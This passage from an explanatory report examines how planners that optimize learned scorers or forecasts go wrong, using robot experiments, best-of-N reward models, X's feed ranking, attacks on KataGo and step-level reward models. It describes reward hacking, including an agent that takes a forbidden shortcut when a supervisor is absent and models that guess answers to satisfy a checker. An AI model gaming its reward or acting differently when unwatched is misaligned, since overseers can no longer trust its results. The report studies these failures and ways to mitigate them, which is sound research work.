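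The bound covers one decision at a time. A robot replans at every step, and each choice affects what it faces next. A run can therefore still go badly after a series of choices that each looked safe, as when the hopper fell.

### Why the accuracy test gave no warning

The bound depends on the scorer's errors on the planner's own proposals, which a held-out test doesn't measure. One scorer trained on 500 drawer labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores on the planner's 256 proposals had a correlation of 0.07 with the true values, barely better than guessing.

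The labelled clips came from runs with random disturbance ranging from none to a great deal, so many pairs were probably easy to tell apart. But the planner needed the scorer to rank 256 slightly different versions of the same movement. The test could also underestimate a scorer. The hopper's scorer correlated only 0.08 with the true reward on individual steps in the labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

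The same problem is clearer with the human labels. They matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide, and the scorer trained on them had the best held-out accuracy, but hard search did worse against it than against any other drawer scorer in the table. The person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 undecided pairs instead, the drawer never opened, apparently because the planner needed the close comparisons that people find hardest.

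Forecasts of events raise the same problem as scores. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training rewards a model for matching observed futures, while a planner needs it to rank untried ones correctly. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the model is accurate and well calibrated, and the developers test it on separate data, yet none of the predicted benefit is real. Optimization has moved the decision to a region with very little data, where the model is wrong.

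A better test checks the scorer on the plans it will have to compare. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) freezes the planner's final candidates, draws 128 of them and runs each in a simulator. When the planner has picked a bad plan, the fault is in the prediction if the planner would have picked well given the true futures, and in the objective otherwise.

In the clinic example, Plan C (the useless reorganisation) fails because its outcome was predicted wrongly, and Plan B fails because the objective is flawed. This test would show which problem the health service had, but no health service can try out 128 plans. A simulator could replace the real trials only if it included the patients who left the list.

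### What reduced the damage

Bakshi and Bose compared several remedies. The "cautious ensemble" below uses five scorers and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. The "calibrated search" applies the rule with the best guarantee, using an error spread estimated from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
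| Starting policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Plain average of the 256 plans | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble helped greatly on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the arm had been heading for a corner outside the data. Its five scorers are likely to disagree about places outside their training data. The ensemble helped little with human labels and not at all on the plate task. Scorers trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

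The calibrated search first checks how often the scorer and a judge rank the same proposal higher in a pair. If they agree on 75% of the pairs, it estimates a correlation of about 0.71 and sets the error spread at about 0.71 times the spread of the scores. If they agree on half or fewer, the planner doesn't search. The method kept 94% of the starting policy's reward on the drawer task with synthetic labels and 86% on the plate task.

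Bakshi and Bose call conservative search the safest of the remedies they tried, and the table supports them. But on both of those tasks it earned slightly less than a plain average of the plans, which uses no scorer. With human labels it matched the plain average by not searching. It beat the starting policy only on the hopper, and on the window task it lost some of the benefit of searching because it was too cautious. So conservative search mostly limits the harm a bad scorer can do, and a developer still needs a better scorer to gain much.

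The rule also needs a judge whose mistakes differ from the scorer's. In the main tests the judge was the true reward, which real developers don't have. When one of the two researchers ranked the 100 pairs for the scorer trained on their own labels, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. Correcting for the many pairs that people called ties also raised the first result to 10 out of 10.

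Collecting labels on the planner's own behavior helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 drawer pairs, let the planner search against it, and then used another 250 labels on clips of the planner's resulting behavior. Hard search against the new scorer earned 834, compared with 504 for a scorer trained with all 500 labels on the original clips. Combined with the cautious ensemble, it earned 975, more than the starting policy.

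This remedy brings back part of outcome grading, because the planner has to carry out its plans before anyone can label the results. That is a minor problem in a simulator, but the health service would have to try some of the overrated plans on patients.

### A forecast that refuses lessons

Conservative search limits how far a planner can move towards high scores. A learned forecast can also be used to check what a planner learns. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built agents that forecast how a new experience would change their behaviour before they learn from it.

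The agent first trains on data that contains no hacking and learns to estimate the total reward that any way of behaving will earn. Later, when a reward differs from its prediction, it makes two copies of itself. One copy trains for a while on the old data plus the new experience, and the other trains on the old data alone. The agent then uses its current estimate to score how each copy behaves. It keeps the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

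In one small gridworld, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. An ordinary learner learns to keep pressing the cell, which moves the box down. The new agent predicts that learning from those 5 points would lead it to push the box down. Its current estimate gives that behaviour a lower score, so it discards the experience.

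The researchers tested the check on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. Ordinary learners hacked the reward, while agents with the check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, the agents with the check did much better than agents that stopped learning after the clean data, so the check did more than prevent change.

They also prove that if the estimate is within ε of the true return for both copies, an accepted experience can lower the forecast true return by at most 2ε. For example, with ε = 1, the estimate could be 1 point too high for the worse copy and 1 point too low for the better one, which would hide a loss of 2 points.

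When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check, the agent learned from its original reward estimate, which they had frozen after the clean training. In five of the seven tasks, this agent still matched the agent trained on the true reward. In a gridworld where a supervisor is sometimes absent, it went back to taking a forbidden shortcut. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, actual performance collapsed while the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could earn.

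A learned estimate can therefore be good enough to screen out hacks and still be dangerous to maximize. The comparison is imperfect because the agents with the check also kept updating their estimate as they learned. But it fits the earlier argument for using a forecast as a veto, since these agents got no reward for passing the check. The check worked less well when the researchers gave rejected experiences a large penalty instead of discarding them. The penalty trained the forecast copies to avoid the hack too, so the forecasts no longer showed where the experience would have led.

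The method needs an estimate that is sound to begin with. Opryshko and colleagues say it would not have stopped the boat that circled to collect points if the estimate had already been trained to assign value to those points. In another gridworld, a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the agent. The check worked there only when the forecasts tracked the actual condition of the tomatoes. A health service would similarly have to forecast actual waiting times.

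### From robots to language models

The bound follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any planner that chooses among scored proposals, including a language model that writes 256 plans for a health service. The size of the losses may differ for other planners, because the robots' scorers were small networks trained on at most a few thousand labels, and each robot replanned at every step, which gave it many chances to make a mistake.

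Language models have a close equivalent in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers and a learned reward model picks the one it scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this in *From Curiosity to Caution* with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model tended to prefer long, detailed answers, including wrong ones.

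To fix this, Yu and colleagues subtracted points from answers that looked unfamiliar. A second network learned to imitate the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and a large imitation error marked an answer as unusual. With this penalty, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 81.1% on the school mathematics and 11.0% on the harder problems. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer did better on the harder problems, at 22.1%. Yu and colleagues also argue that methods like the calibrated search, which limit how far the whole selection moves, are too conservative because they penalise every unusual answer equally. The window task also supports this argument.

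However, search against a learned scorer often works well. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with up to 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers had below-average accuracy in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One of the six used a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can fail too. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 7.6 percentage points. *KARL* (2026) reports that a small model, which forecasts a search agent's chance of success after each step, is enough to steer a stronger model towards better results. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) finds that search helps most where a program can check the final answer, and can make results worse where the scores are only weakly related to correctness.

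Gui and colleagues found that a scorer's ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as a special test of its top scores did. They measured accuracy on the same kind of answers as those available for selection, whereas Bakshi and Bose's held-out clips differed from what their planner proposed. This may explain why the finding seems to contradict the drawer result.

The number of human judgements used to train a scorer also limits how much search can achieve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only about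 40% over that range. Their theory implies that developers with fewer comparisons should search less.

Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than the best current ones, on questions whose answers a program or another model could grade. Stronger scorers should make fewer mistakes, but stronger planners also propose more varied plans. Even Go programs that beat every human have blind spots, which attackers found by searching for them. A plan for a health service has no answer key, so nobody would notice the scorer becoming less accurate as the planner searched more extensively.

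Testing with a small search can also miss flaws that matter in a larger one. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw affecting only the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until the planner tries about a thousand candidates. If the health service checks its forecaster by picking the best of 32 plans and then lets the planner pick from 10,000, the check will have missed the top thousandth of scores, where the chosen plan will almost certainly lie.

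## Observation: systems in use that choose by predicted outcomes

Systems that choose by predicted outcomes have been in everyday use for years. Social media feeds rank posts by how a model expects each user to react, and Go programs pick moves by their predicted chance of winning. Some developers also train language models on forecasts of whether a line of reasoning will reach the right answer. Nobody built these systems to compare forecasts with outcome grading, so they provide only indirect evidence about how the two compare.

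### How X scores a post

X, then called Twitter, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in March 2023. Each time a user opened the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 posts and narrowed them down. For each remaining post, a neural network predicted how likely the user was to like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the formula that turned these predictions into a score:

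score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all reactions

Twitter's algorithm gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that predicted complaints, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", also had a high weight. X has since revised the weights, cutting the one for a reply to 5 in the version it published in August 2026.

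Suppose a user would probably enjoy a friend's holiday photo without having much to say about it, but might well argue with a politician they detest.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with reply weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.235 | 0.15 |
| Detested politician's post | 2% | 5% | 0.685 | 0.26 |

The politician's post comes first under both sets of weights, even though every forecast in the table is correct. Li and Gao point out that predicting reactions is a forecasting task, while the platform has to judge how much each reaction is worth. If users don't want to see the politician, the platform has misjudged those values. Plan B won in the same way, because the model accurately forecast a quantity that was the wrong one to use.

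### What users thought of the posts

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the posts in a single random order and said for each whether they wanted to see posts like it.

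Readers liked the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological political posts, by 0.18. The ranked posts also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

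Twitter's own randomised tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The forecasts therefore apparently worked as intended, even though users wanted the ranked political posts less than unranked ones. The damage was modest compared with the case of the robot arm that stopped opening the drawer, since users still slightly preferred the ranked posts on average.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten posts each user said they valued most. It was less angry, partisan and hostile, but the drop in partisanship and hostility came mainly from showing fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Forecasting what users say they want might therefore create a different problem, which is less exposure to the other side. However, the team had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and the participants were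 younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### The reply predictor

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues traced part of the problem to replies. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts users followed tended to match their values, while posts promoted by the ranking tended to conflict with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but that people often replied to posts whose values they didn't share.

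A feed that learns from those replies will predict more of them and show more of the posts that provoke them. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a feed that drifts further from what users care about as it gets better at reading their behaviour. Similarly, a more accurate predictor in the loan experiment would have brought back more of the hack. But the X study was observational, so it can't prove that the weight on replies caused the mismatch.

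Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported that explanation, responding that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke angry reactions. Bier said X had known this and had given the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an anonymous, AI-assisted walkthrough of the published code, describes a smaller change. The code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other and the post is original. In the example, the friend's photo would then score 0.30 and rank above the politician's post at 0.26, with no change to any forecast.

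X seems to have noticed the problem and checked its remedy by observing the effects in use. Milli and colleagues say platforms routinely test ranking algorithms on users to find which best keep people coming back. Such a platform evaluates each post in advance but judges the ranking algorithm by its actual outcomes, so we can't attribute the harm in its feeds to forecasting alone.

Changing the weights may not solve everything. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election, and asked why posts linking to unreliable sources got so much exposure. Different weights did little to reduce that exposure and sometimes increased it. A threshold that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did help. Li and Gao treat replies and quotations as signs of thought, but that interpretation seems to conflict with Bier's account,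 in which many of the predicted replies were angry. The threshold might work better on posts that link to unreliable sources than on posts that start fights.

### What changes when the ranking changes

Ranked feeds also contained more hostility in other audits. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39% more toxic content in the "For You" feed than in the chronological one, with a margin of error from 14% to 70%. The increase was 80% for left-leaning users, but there was no significant effect for right-leaning users.

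Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a randomised experiment to measure how feeds affect people over time, which a comparison of two feeds can't show. In summer 2023 they paid X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, moving to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on wellbeing or on how much people disliked the other party.

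Moving people off the ranked feed didn't reverse the shift. The feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists afterwards, which may explain why the shift lasted.

The published formula scores one post at a time and has no term for a user's later opinions, so the political shift looks like a side effect. A system trained on each user's total activity over several months could have learned to cause such shifts if they made people use X more. Grading by long-run outcomes would perhaps have been worse for feeds, but none of these studies tested this.

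*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a platform can rank posts differently without losing its users. The study used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on X, Facebook and Reddit for up to six months. It tested five alternative rankings, including one that promoted posts a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Users also reported slightly fewer good experiences.

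The rise on X suggests that the company's formula wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, which makes it harder to say how strongly the feed optimized anything. A user who reads ten posts out of 1,500 candidates sees the top 0.7%. That is fairly strong selection, and the optimizer's curse should make some of those forecasts too high. People who write posts also adapt to whatever the ranking promotes. But X also applies filters and other adjustments, so the posts users see depend less on the forecasts.

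Outsiders can't measure that link well. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined X's 2025 code release, about 615,000 lines, and found 13 places where working code relied on models, settings or lists that X hadn't published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

### A Go program's forecast under attack

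The designers of a Go program want it to win, and the rules determine who has won. The measured outcome is the one the designers want, whereas replies can differ from satisfaction. So when a Go program loses from a winning position, the error is in its forecast or its search.

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go better than any human. Its value network estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position, and learned to do so from the results of games KataGo played against itself. To choose a move, KataGo explores possible continuations, rates the positions they lead to and favours moves that lead to high ratings. Each position it examines is roughly one "visit", so more visits mean a more extensive search.

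*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained to beat KataGo. The opponent steers the game towards an unusual arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudges, then captures a large group. It could win even when KataGo searched with ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the same approach and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

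KataGo would have avoided the capture if its forecast had shown the danger in time, so the forecast must have rated the positions leading up to it too highly until the capture was unavoidable. More search didn't reliably help, presumably because the network also overrated most of the extra positions. Plan C, the useless reorganisation with an excellent forecast, has the same failure.

Training the value network on real results did not prevent the blind spot. The most likely explanation is that such positions rarely came up when KataGo played itself.

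KataGo's developer tried to repair the network by training it on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained new attackers against the repaired versions. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network, which used 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added more examples, including some from that attacker. Another attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits per move.

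The new attacks succeeded less often than the first, so the extra training did help, and it may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the new attacks were variations on the old one, using shapes that a human player would find easy to handle. Correcting the network's forecast on known examples didn't make it reliable on these variations. The planner of Liu and colleagues, which searched for loopholes, got around new rules in much the same way.

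KataGo wasn't exploiting its own forecast, which is good enough to beat everyone in ordinary games. The forecast's errors made it lose once another system trained to exploit them. A planner rewarded by a forecaster is more like that attacker than like KataGo, since it gains from every plan the forecaster overrates. Its incentive is even more direct, because it needs only a favorable forecast, while the attacker had to win real games.

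The attacks on KataGo show that a very strong forecast can have serious weaknesses, but they don't show that grading moves by results would have removed them. Nobody can play every candidate move in a real match to see which one wins. Older Go programs judged a position largely by playing many quick simulated games from it to the end, and they were far weaker than KataGo. They also differed from it in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether KataGo would have been safer without a forecast.

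### Step scores that are really forecasts

A language model's solution to a mathematics problem may have dozens of steps. Training on the final answer alone doesn't show which steps were good, and paying people to mark each one is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a way to produce the marks automatically. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's mark depends on how often these attempts reach the known correct answer. A second model then learns to predict the marks for new steps.

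Suppose the question is how many patients three doctors see in five days if each sees 12 a day. The answer is 180. A model finishes the solution eight times from each of these opening steps:

| Opening step | Rollouts that reach 180 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36 patients a day" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| "3 + 12 = 15 patients a day" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| "I remember that the answer is 180" | 8 of 8 | 1 |

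The sound step scores well above the mistaken addition, which is how a teacher would rank them. But the opening that contains no reasoning scores highest. Each score estimates the chance that the solution will reach a correct answer from that point, without checking whether the step is valid. A Q-function estimates the same thing when the only reward is 1 point for a correct answer.

The score also depends on the model that finishes the work. A stronger model would more often recover from the mistaken 3 + 12, so the same bad step would get a higher score. The score also varies by chance. If a step truly leads to the right answer half the time, its score from eight rollouts will typically be off by about 0.18.

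In the terms used here, the resulting scorer is an outcome predictor, although people call it a process reward model, a name that suggests an alternative to grading by outcomes. MONA's rule excludes it because its scores come from how the task turned out. The distinction is even less clear in *StepWiser* (2025), whose judge writes out an assessment of each step before giving a verdict but learns which verdicts to give from the results of rollouts.

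Forecasts of this kind can still be useful. The Math-Shepherd team used their scorer both to pick the best of 256 solutions and to train models step by step. The training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. The researchers wanted correct answers, so optimizing a forecast of correct answers helped. The figures don't show how many of the correct answers rested on sound reasoning.

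### Why some laboratories dropped them

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it had tried step scorers without success while developing its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to label steps automatically, and said that a learned step scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking in large-scale training. R1 instead learned to reason mainly from checks on its final answers. DeepSeek also left out the critic and judged each answer by comparing its score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

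Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, dropped the critic from its Kimi k1.5 model that month for a different reason. Even a perfectly accurate critic lowers its estimate when the model makes a mistake, so training discourages the mistake. Moonshot thought a model should be free to explore wrong approaches as long as it eventually recovers, because that is how it learns to correct itself.

Alibaba's Qwen team kept working on step scorers but criticised the rollout method. They reported, also in January 2025, that scorers trained on rollout results were worse at finding mistakes than scorers trained on judgments made by a language model or by people. One would expect this from the example, since a wrong step can still lead to the right answer.

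Some systems still use critics. In April 2025 ByteDance reported that a model with a carefully trained critic scored about 60% on a mathematics competition, compared with 50% for an earlier method that used the same base model and no critic. The 2026 work on KARL showed that forecasts of success also remain useful during search. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether forecasts are accurate enough to justify the resources they require.

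The closest thing to a direct comparison is in mathematics, where developers have trained similar models on forecasts and on measured results. The success of DeepSeek's R1 shows that grading outcomes can work very well when a program can check the answer. This wasn't a controlled test, because R1 also differed from earlier models in size, data and amount of training.

Checking answers instead of predicting them removes the forecaster's errors, but it still rewards correct answers reached without sound reasoning. An answer checker also gives full marks to "I remember that the answer is 180" if 180 is correct. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that rewarding only the final answer encourages models to guess and invent reasoning to support the guess. A step scorer trained on rollouts has the same weakness and can also mispredict the result.
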